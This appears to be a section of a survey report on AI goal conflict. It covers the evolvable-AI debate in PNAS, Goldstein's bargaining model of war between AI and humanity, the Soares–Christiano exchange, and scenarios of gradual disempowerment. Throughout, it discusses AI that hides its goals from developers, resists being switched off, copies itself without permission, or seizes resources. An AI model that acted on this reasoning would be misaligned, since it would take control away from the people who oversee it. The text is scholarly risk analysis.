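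This is partly a decision about how to use the word. Someone who pays a false invoice loses the money whether or not the program that wrote it had a stake, and Boudry agrees that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. His argument also concerns a model already in use, but during training, what a model writes affects which version developers end up with, as it did with Karnofsky's grader. Training doesn't keep or discard whole systems, but it can still produce a model that misleads people.

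*The Selfish Machine?* considers an AI that understands what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness to be selected. Boudry and Friederich say this threatens their argument only if the AI is already selfish, and Hendrycks was supposed to explain why it would be. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks, but an AI could also have a reason to hide an unselfish goal. Suppose a system wants to make bottles and expects its developers to replace it with one that doesn't. Pretending to share their priorities could get more bottles made, even if the system puts no value on its own existence. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because they don't involve natural selection.

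Two other writers whom Boudry quotes doubt that there will be a single AI system to have goals. The engineer Eric Drexler points out that AI development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, and does not make whole systems compete to survive. He also expects many AI systems to be temporary assemblies, in which dozens of models run for a brief task and then stop. For example, one model might forecast the town's demand for electricity, another draw up the night's schedule, and a third send the switching orders. Each would run for only a few minutes and would have no continued existence to protect.

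Séb Krier, who works at Google, makes a similar criticism of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI. He thinks the group's *Plan A* assumes that AI will arrive as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals, and that AI developers talk about their systems' motivations because doing so is useful and predictive. Boudry thinks the first part of the reply misses the point, because he takes Krier to be asking whether even one AI has goals coherent enough for us to treat it as a single agent.

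Whether a target persists depends on the system. If the three grid models share a file with the instruction "keep the computing centre at 80 megawatts", they can keep to that target all night, even though none of them runs for more than a few minutes. If a town councillor then moves the houses to another line, the models could make the same adjustment that a single controller would have planned. If each model instead works from its own instructions and passes nothing on to the others, the group might lose the target after the first unexpected change. Drexler's observation suggests that lasting conflict with such systems is less likely, but it doesn't rule it out.

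### The exchange in *PNAS*

In 2026 two Hungarian biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels challenged the domestication argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, discusses AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

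One small ecosystem of this kind is Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray wrote on a laptop. In it, short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs, which copied themselves faster, spread first. Then parasites appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by hyper-parasites and defences against infection.

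Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with domestic animals gives false comfort. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they point out that farmers select for traits like coat colour or the taste of milk, which have little to do with whether people can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals largely because people have more of it. The three also note that anyone can copy and modify a model once its developers have published its parameters. Even if a company selects for obedience, people who use the model later may select for the ability to hold attention or evade filters.

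In a *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses the arguments of his essay, Boudry replied that many people selecting for different things are still breeders. Medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and their varied preferences produced many kinds of dogs and crops. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes. He gave a similar answer about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding programs produce modified versions of themselves. He argued that people are still in control because they chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce.

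On cognitive ability, Boudry pointed to chess computers, which developers have made stronger for decades. They now easily beat the best human players and are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill does not by itself create a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about a system with a web browser and a bank account, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, none of which can keep the computer switched on.

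The reply came out on 2 July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make several points:

- Developers will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.
- Deception gives an AI leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. An AI could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variations that its copies inherit.
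- Researchers have already observed AI systems copying themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and copying themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Evolution did not produce this behaviour, but the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

They also argue that when society could collapse, regulators should act on the worst case rather than wait for certainty.

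Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently dog breeders, too, judged animals by their outward behaviour. He also thinks precaution can do harm when people count only the dangers of acting. In his view, opposition to nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths through air pollution from burning fossil fuels instead.

The example with the 1,000 programs helps show where the two sides disagree about testing. Suppose the programs that hide are also slightly better at their paid work, so the company makes 10% more copies of each one that passes the test. The company can still keep them from spreading if it catches more than one in eleven in each round. That supports Boudry, because even a weak test is enough if it keeps catching some of them. But if the hidden programs learn to pass the test every time, their number relative to the ordinary ones will double about every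 seven rounds. And a failure that occurs once in a million uses may not appear in any test, which would leave the company with nothing to select against. A single failure of this kind could cause a catastrophe, which was not a risk in dog breeding.

Both sides accept that natural selection among self-replicating AI systems, without human supervision, could produce selfish and dominant machines. Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose. *The Selfish Machine?* already called this a grave danger. The biologists accept that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution and, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, recognise that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely.

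They disagree about how close the danger is. An AI that can copy itself meets only part of Lewontin's definition, since the copies must also have inheritable differences that affect their survival. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses lack any source of such variation. Boudry writes in one essay that a desire to dominate would take thousands of generations of blind selection, and in the other he writes of millions of rounds. The difference matters for software, because a program that copied itself every hour would go through 8,760 generations in a year but need 114 years for a million. Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable criteria in another letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, because regulators can't otherwise tell when a system has moved from breeding towards uncontrolled evolution.

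They also disagree about how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good, and he points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he grants one exception, that early humans drove several large animals to extinction. But he argues that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas escaped AIs would have to compete with obedient ones. His optimism therefore depends on people having obedient AIs that are capable enough to stop the escaped ones.

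### Machines that do not care

Some philosophers object more generally that nothing matters to a computer, so it can't really want anything, whether that is to dominate people or to fetch coffee. John Haugeland argued that computers don't "give a damn", and Anthony Chemero restated the objection for language models in 2023.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo offers an account of what AI lacks. His school, the enactive approach, starts from living cells. A cell constantly rebuilds itself with materials from its surroundings. It has to let nutrients in while keeping itself separate from everything outside, and it dies if it fails, so things can be good or bad for it. A language model differs because its structure stays the same whatever it writes.

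Di Paolo can imagine a machine that would care. Its parts would depend on each other and on the outside world, and it would constantly be at risk of breaking down. He describes a robot whose skills fade without practice, but which can overheat when it practises. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars and tell them to go instead. Such a robot would have *needs*, in this report's terms, and could come into conflict with its owners over its own welfare.

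The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Di Paolo holds that survival can't be a subgoal, because a creature that truly cares puts its own existence first. But Hinton's argument requires only that the system act to stay in operation, while Di Paolo is describing what it would take for the system to care whether it does. A guided missile has nothing at stake and destroys itself when it succeeds, but it turns when the aircraft turns, so the pilot has to treat it as pursuing the plane whether or not it has desires.

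Other philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, think that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention this view in a reply to critics of their work on whether humanity will survive AI. Cappelen and Dever also hold that the content of an AI's goals depends partly on its environment, so finding out what a system is trying to do would mean looking at its surroundings as well as inside the computer. Di Paolo looks for desire in how a system maintains itself, so the two sides could agree on every fact about a chatbot's behaviour and still disagree about whether it wants anything.

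### Does it matter whether the goals are real?

Whether a machine really has goals of its own often doesn't matter for predicting what it will do. Boudry and Friederich accept that people can apply Dennett's intentional stance even to a chess program, although they would call such a program selfish only figuratively. The argument that AI is dangerous also depends little on whether its goals are real. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that "at least one of us" takes talk of goals literally, yet all three make the same argument that AIs may come to seek power.

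An as-if goal must predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. If nobody changed the wiring, the fixed-rule controller and the planning controller from the first section could behave alike for years, and engineers could rightly say that both acted as if they wanted 80 megawatts for the computing centre. Only the planner would still fit that description after the residents moved their street to another line.

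So people who worry about conflict should ask how general and lasting a machine's goals are, which they can investigate without settling whether the goals are real. Much of Boudry's argument can be put in these terms. His claim that a computer's goals are narrow and dependent on context is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be false. He also says that the goals involve no self, which may be true and still make no difference to the residents.

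The literal question still matters for other purposes. If nothing is good or bad for the controller, the company does it no wrong by switching it off, and the controller has no welfare for a mediator to weigh against the town's. The answer may also decide whether the controller counts as a party to the conflict or only as a cause of harm.

### Avoiding the truck without fearing it

The main reply to this objection is that a machine can protect itself and gather resources without an instinct for either. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI keeps the robot out of the way of trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. People avoid such dangers out of fear, but a machine can avoid them by planning.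 The supplement argues that the danger to humans comes from what the machine does, whatever its reason for doing it.

Boudry and Friederich do not answer this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, which leaves instrumental convergence out of scope. Elsewhere Boudry calls the argument weak and speculative. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his essay about brooms, he says it rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are linked. That would be a good objection to the claim that intelligence alone produces a will to live, but the coffee robot avoids the truck because of the task it already has.

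The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a better objection. She told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks intelligence doesn't work like that. She is right that people don't behave this way, but there are at least two possible explanations. People may not pursue goals by calculating what would help most. Or they may calculate to some extent but also care about other things, such as their time, their friends and staying out of prison. If the second explanation is right, we can't assume that a machine whose only goal was to get the coffee would show the same restraint. Even such a machine might have little to gain from extreme measures, though, as Russell's example of the off switch showed.

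The Skeptic article argues that machines will probably lack aggression and a lust for power, but will also lack empathy, fairness and respect. Evolution gave humans these restraints as well as their vices. The article predicts that economic pressure will produce AIs with more autonomy, because the better a system's decisions are, the more there is to gain from taking humans out of the loop. It also argues that limited goals are difficult to specify, because a system can always do more to make sure it meets them, just as the system with an order for 300 bottles could always use more energy to make sure it completed the order.

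If this reply is right, the critics are wrong that a machine without drives has nothing to fight for. They are still right that there is no reason to expect an AI to hate people, enjoy dominating them or take revenge unless something in its training or history produced such tendencies. They are also right that planning and instinct produce different kinds of self-preservation, which lead to different behaviour.

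Suppose the coffee robot is halfway across the street when its owner decides to switch it off, because a second robot is already at the counter and certain to bring the coffee. If the first robot's only goal is for the coffee to arrive, it has no reason to resist. An animal in its place would still try to stay alive. The robot might resist if its goal were to deliver the coffee itself, or if it estimated that the second robot could fail, so the owner would need to know its exact goal.

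## The view that clashing goals need not end in violence

Some philosophers accept that the goals of AI systems may clash with people's goals but doubt that violence will follow, because both sides usually lose something through violence that they could keep by making a deal. Even if the coffee robot insists on delivering the coffee itself, its owner could let it finish the trip and switch it off afterwards, without either having to harm the other.

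Rory Svarc defends this view in *Defending Alignment* by comparing AI systems to nation-states. He is replying to *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that companies will build AI workers that pursue long-term goals and favour some people's welfare over others'. They expect such systems to come into significant conflict with humans. Svarc points out that governments already fit this description. They save for the distant future, maintain armies when nobody is threatening them, and favour their own citizens. This alone gives us little reason to think that states will destroy humanity. Anyone who thought so would have to explain how it might happen, for instance by citing nuclear weapons and the character of the people likely to control them. Svarc finds no such explanation for AI in *AI Survival Stories*, and he adds that an AI could want power without wanting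 it enough to destroy humanity for it.

Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the general point but see two differences between states and AI. States are at peace partly because each fears the damage the other could do. Such deterrence requires roughly comparable power, and people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. The other difference is the length of time, since *AI Survival Stories* is about the next few thousand years. Over such a period, states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would add up to about 26% over 3,000 years.

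The comparison with states also depends on what "destroy" means. *AI Survival Stories* counts humanity as destroyed if people lose the ability to control their own destiny, even if they all survive. States have rarely exterminated each other, but they have often conquered and colonised other peoples. Svarc's analogy is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about the loss of self-government.

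### Why fighting needs an explanation

Political scientists have long asked why states fight despite the losses they suffer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon points out that whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both why war looked attractive to one side and what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred. Fearon concentrates on rational leaders who act for their state as a whole, leaving aside leaders who misjudge the losses and those who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer.

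*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Simon Goldstein, 2025) applies this bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can predict what others will do and plan around it, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, sustained violence for the sake of some goal, whether waged by one AI or by many together.

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing 100 units of resources. If they fight, the AI has a 70% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. Fighting is then worth 60 units to the AI (70 minus 10) and 20 to humans (30 minus 10). Any split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 units is at least as good for both sides as a war. In Goldstein's own version, war instead destroys part of the resources being divided. If it destroys a fifth of them, war is worth 56 units to the AI and 24 to humans, and the acceptable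 splits give the AI between 56 and 76.

A peaceful split can be unfair. If the AI starts with only 10 units, it gains by going to war, so humans would have to hand over at least 50 to prevent war.

Hostile intent can make a deal impossible. Fearon's argument that both sides can prefer a deal to war doesn't cover states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. If harming people were worth an extra 25 units to the AI, fighting would be worth 85 to it. Humans would rather fight than give it more than 80, so no deal would satisfy both. But Goldstein thinks war could also break out without any wish to do harm, and he concentrates on three other causes.

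### Disagreement about who would win

War becomes more likely when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose humans think they have a 60% chance of winning, while the AI still puts its own chance at 70%. Humans now expect 50 units from a war and demand at least that much. The AI demands at least 60, but there are only 100 units to share.

A smaller disagreement would not prevent a deal. If humans put their chance of winning at 45%, they would demand only 35 units, and both sides would still accept a split giving the AI between 60 and 65. In general, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120%, because avoiding a fight saves them 20 units in total.

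Goldstein gives several reasons why it would be hard to predict who would win a war between humans and AI. There has never been one, and biological weapons might be useless against computers. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into a chance of military victory. Researchers also have little insight into how trained systems reach their decisions, and those systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

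Both sides could be equally unsure, so difficulty alone would not make them disagree. Goldstein adds that AIs may analyse evidence very differently from people, and that people may be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI can only be a docile tool may put the human chance of victory at 100%. In the example, that person would demand 90 units.

The two sides may be unable to settle a disagreement about the odds by talking, because they may have private information and good reasons to hide it. Fearon mentions a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that rational parties who know each other to be rational can't "agree to disagree" about the odds, since each would treat the other's confidence as evidence. But an AI that admitted a weakness would get a worse deal, and one that proved its strength by describing a planned cyberattack would give people time to prevent it. Since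 either side might be bluffing, neither can simply believe the other's claims.

### Deals that will not last

Two sides can agree on the odds of winning and still fight if they expect those odds to change. Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 70% to 95%, and that it can then renegotiate any earlier split. Fighting will be worth 85 units to the AI by then, so humans can expect at most 15. Fighting now is worth 20 to them, so they may prefer to attack before the odds shift. The AI may foresee this and attack first.

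Fearon asks why the side that is growing stronger doesn't make concessions to keep the peace. In this example, the AI would make up for the humans' later loss by giving them 5 units now. But the AI can't always give enough in advance.

Suppose the resources yield 100 units a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps all the income from then on. A war at the start is worth 290 units to humans, which is 30% of 1,000, minus the cost of 10. If they wait a year, the AI will have a 95% chance of winning the remaining 900 units, so it will leave them at most 55 of those units. Even if it gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would end up with at most 155.

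A permanent deal giving humans 300 units and the AI 700 would be better for both, because a war at the start is worth only 690 to the AI. But humans can't rely on the AI to keep the deal once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. It would not prevent a deal if the AI's chance of winning a war rose only to 75% and stayed there. In that case, humans could get up to 235 units after the first year, and the AI could easily give them enough during the first year to make peace worthwhile.

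Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden changes in power. He thinks AI systems may acquire some abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and that AIs could speed up progress by improving other AIs. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. Two countries may be unable to divide a strategic hilltop peacefully because whichever gets it can demand more later. Goldstein thinks an AI's off switch poses the same problem. An AI that lets people keep a working switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, this AI might prefer a compromise, and so might the people, but any compromise about the switch changes how much each side can demand next time.

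People's needs can also rule out a deal. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of winning as before, but people need at least 45 of the original 100 units to survive. The AI will not accept less than 60, so every split it accepts leaves them with 40 or less. They could not survive on that, whereas a war gives them a 30% chance of surviving. Fearon doubts that issues are often truly indivisible, because one side can usually offer something else in exchange. That would help here only if the AI could offer a substitute for what people need to live. People's needs are enough to make them fight, even though the AI needs nothing for its own welfare.

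### Wars without limits

Goldstein's third cause mainly explains why a war might escalate once it had begun. He describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both do best when both choose limited war, but choosing it makes sense for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

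The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can coordinate on limits to their fighting by using *focal points*, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. The shore of an island is one, because an attack across the water is plainly a new step. Other examples are the distinctions between nuclear and conventional weapons and between soldiers and civilians. Such limits often work because each side has something similar to lose, so an army that spares the enemy's cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own.

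Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing from a war with AI. An AI may have no civilians, so people would have none to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing other humans. He suggests making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

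### No hatred, but plenty of intent

Goldstein's three main causes are structural in the political scientist's sense, and none of them is an emotion. An AI can disagree with people about the odds of winning, become stronger, or lack cities of its own without hating people or fearing death.

A war between humans and AI could be emotional on the human side only. Goldstein adds that people could become afraid as AIs grow more capable. Ethnic groups that once lived together peacefully have sometimes gone to war in a similar way, after one began to fear for its safety. Politicians could also blame AIs for unemployment and attack them to distract from other problems.

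Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that trying to keep an AI under control could itself provoke a war. If an AI and humanity could each destroy the other, the AI might see people as a threat and deliberately try to eliminate them. A promise not to use a weapon might fail to reassure the AI, partly because people may still have the weapon the following year (the commitment problem).

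The AI in Goldstein's model acts without hatred but with intent. It has goals, reasons about what people will do, and chooses war because it expects to gain. Bentham would call the harm it does in defeating people directly intentional, like Tyrrell killing the king for plunder. So the model supports the claim that war is possible with "no hostility" or "no emotions or needs", but it doesn't cover a system with no goals. In a discussion of *Will AI and humanity go to war?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which people can't negotiate with. If so, there would be no bargaining and, in Goldstein's sense, no war, though many people could die.

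Another reader doubted that there would be one human side and one AI side. Goldstein replied that the model needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. Divisions among people matter too, since a government's deal with an AI might harm another country or the government's own poorer citizens.

### Making peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that they can trade with people. Trade creates wealth that a war would destroy.

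Suppose peaceful trade adds 30 units to the original 100, and all 30 disappear if the two sides fight. The overconfident humans still demand 50 and the AI still demands 60, but there are now 130 units to share, so a deal is possible. Trade helps less when the AI's power is growing fast, because an AI that can soon do all the work itself may have little reason to keep buying human labour. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways catastrophic conflict could still arise.

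Advanced AIs may also be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, and use them when they bargain with each other, as Anthony DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. If an AI could prove to people, in a way they could check, that it would keep to the 300–700 split for ten years, they would have no reason to attack it in the first year. But such an AI could also commit itself to rejecting any split that gave it less than 79 of the original 100 units. People would then have to accept a bad deal or fight a war that would be even worse for them.

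### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs whose power is broadly comparable to humanity's. He notes that the model doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens. If the AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose only a tenth of a unit by fighting, it would refuse any split that left people with more than 0.2 of the 100 units. Another LessWrong reader doubted that "human level" is a wide range. If AIs pass through it quickly, the period in which people can bargain with them will be short, and especially dangerous because power is about to shift.

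People might have more to bargain with if there were many powerful AIs and some of them were on humanity's side. Cappelen and colleagues give a simple model of this. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each AI has a 20% chance of sharing human values. If there is only one AI, people have a 20% chance of surviving. If there are thousands, about a fifth will be on humanity's side, and if all the AIs bargain peacefully, that fifth might secure about a fifth of the resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. But Cappelen and colleagues add that the AIs might fight each other instead, that the hostile or indifferent ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and that the ones on humanity's side might be less capable.

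### What would it cost to let people live?

Even a very powerful AI might spare people if doing so took almost none of its resources. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still kill them. It could burn the living world for energy, or take so much of the sun's energy that the Earth froze. It could use the Earth as well as the asteroids. Soares also thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever in case they built a rival.

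Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied in a comment that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which would hardly matter if it planned to spread across the universe. Another commenter thought that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, so watching people would also take few resources.

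Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment or treating fictional characters well. If an AI cared about people even that much, it would probably leave them alive. Soares replied that his post was about an AI that did not care about people at all. He thinks making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also suspects that an AI that cared about something resembling humans might replace them with a version it liked better.

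The two positions are closer than they look. In the bottle-maker's rule, *b* is what the system gains by taking something from people, and *w* is the weight it gives to harming them. If *w* is exactly zero, even a very small *b* can make the system kill people, as Soares says. If *b* is a billionth of everything the system has, even a slight concern for people will outweigh that gain. But a slight dislike could also make it kill them when it would otherwise have no reason to. An AI's attitude to people therefore matters most when the AI is so powerful that people can neither stop it nor offer it much.

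Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He considered indifference a less likely reason than several others, above all a struggle between powerful AIs. AI civilisation as a whole would lose little from a delay of a few days, but a single AI could lose its share of the universe to a faster rival. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people because it had no easier way to make sure they could not defeat it.

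In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt first estimated a 50% chance that an AI whose goals clashed with human goals would kill more than 99% of people if it took over. He later lowered this to about 20%, and estimated a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. All of these numbers are personal guesses, and they depend heavily on what the AI values.

### What people could lose without violence

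An AI that never attacks anyone could still leave people much worse off. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that could follow if AI systems became very powerful: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He mostly assumes that AIs will gain this power and asks what would happen next.

*Domination* means that AIs have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. AIs might gain this power by force, but that is risky because people could retaliate with their own AIs or ally with some AIs against others. An AI might do better to become rich and employ people. Some philosophers would not call that domination if the workers benefited, while others would because the AI would be using its power for its own ends. Bales adds that critics already accuse states and international institutions of using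 trade and loans to control poorer countries, and that AIs might do the same with people.

The case for domination depends on AIs being in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from human labour or something to fear from human resistance. A much stronger AI might have no reason to dominate people.

*Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, including to get food and shelter. This can happen even if AIs are strong enough to ignore people. For example, an AI could buy most of the farmland and electricity and leave too little for everyone else. Bales thinks the danger is greatest if AIs have goals that cover long periods and vast areas, though enough systems with modest goals might together use up what people need.

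Cappelen and colleagues doubt that competition for resources would leave people poor but alive, because whatever led an AI to reduce them to subsistence would also lead it to take the rest. The bargaining model suggests one reason it might not take everything. In the first example, people would do better by fighting if they received less than 20 units, so the AI has a reason to leave them that much. But that amount depends on how well people could fight, not on how much they need to live well.

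*Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. The AIs might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that could survive a first strike and would make an attack too damaging to the AIs. People could live well in this future but have no say in almost everything that happened in the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether that would count as disempowerment, since people would still control their small part of the galaxy. He thinks the arguments for the more extreme outcomes are speculative, because they require AIs that are far more capable than people and have goals with almost no limits.

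## The view that harm can come from a system in which nobody intends it

The AIs in Bales's and Goldstein's scenarios pursue their own goals, but other writers think people could lose their influence, and perhaps their livelihoods, to machines that have no goals. This is the strongest reading of "without intent". Any harm would come from the way many people and machines affect each other, much as a traffic jam can form even though every driver only wants to get home.

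### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, when someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this division leaves out the harm a technology can do by changing people's incentives. They call for a *structural* perspective on risk, using the word much as political scientists do when they discuss the causes of war.

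One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause the war and widen it. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, they contributed to the war while working as intended.

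AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state having weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile missile launchers in sensor data, a state that expected to lose its weapons might escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Like the wars Goldstein describes, a war that began this way would result from a shift in power, but both sides would be human, and AI would not have to take part in the fighting.

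Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structural risks as dangers that would stay about the same if one person or organisation behaved differently. By contrast, stopping a malicious user can prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident. They compare a structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

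Their main example of an AI accident with structural causes is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

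This example only partly passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test. If the engineers had left the brake on, that particular crash would probably not have happened. The structural claim is more convincing for crashes in general, since other engineers under the same pressure would face the same temptation. A single death can therefore have a structural cause and also be someone's fault, but the word "structural" can obscure the fault. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that people who hear "accident" tend to ask why nobody dealt with the problem, while "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

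### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar contrast between ways AI could cause human extinction or permanent collapse. It distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which a sudden event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions until an event they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

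Suppose a region's hospitals, banks and power company all rely on the same AI service, and each year they dismiss a few more of the people who know how to do the work by hand. An hour's failure in the first year is a nuisance, but ten years later the same failure stops all three at once, and nobody knows how to restart them. This harm occurs without any hostile intent on the part of the service. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents' actions rather than one agent's.

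Such a collapse still needs a trigger. People could also gradually lose their influence over the economy while it keeps growing and nothing collapses.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do, though they admit this is far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these institutions cannot work without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

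If AI did most of this work better or more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and 20 from companies that run AI. If a quarter of the workers went on strike for a year, it would lose 20 units, or a fifth of its revenue. Now suppose that twenty years later wages bring in 10 units and the AI companies bring in 190. The same strike would cost the government 2.5 units out of 200, or just over 1%. One large AI company could take away far more revenue by moving abroad. Ministers might care about workers as much as before and still have to listen to the company first.

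The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, which gets much of its money from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can become less dependent on their citizens and keep the loyalty of elites and the army by sharing the money with them. But even these states need human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. A government with automated security forces would not face that risk.

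Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments in this direction. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on it may fall behind its rivals. They quote an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies increasingly trade with each other because it is faster. Once these companies can do without human workers and customers, they have no commercial reason to protect people's well-being, and their activity eventually becomes harmful.

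If the state responded by taxing the companies and giving everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues point out, people would become even more dependent on the state just as the state was becoming less dependent on them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Every AI in this scenario could be doing exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm doesn't require deliberate action by an AI, because people and institutions following their local incentives could be enough to cause it.

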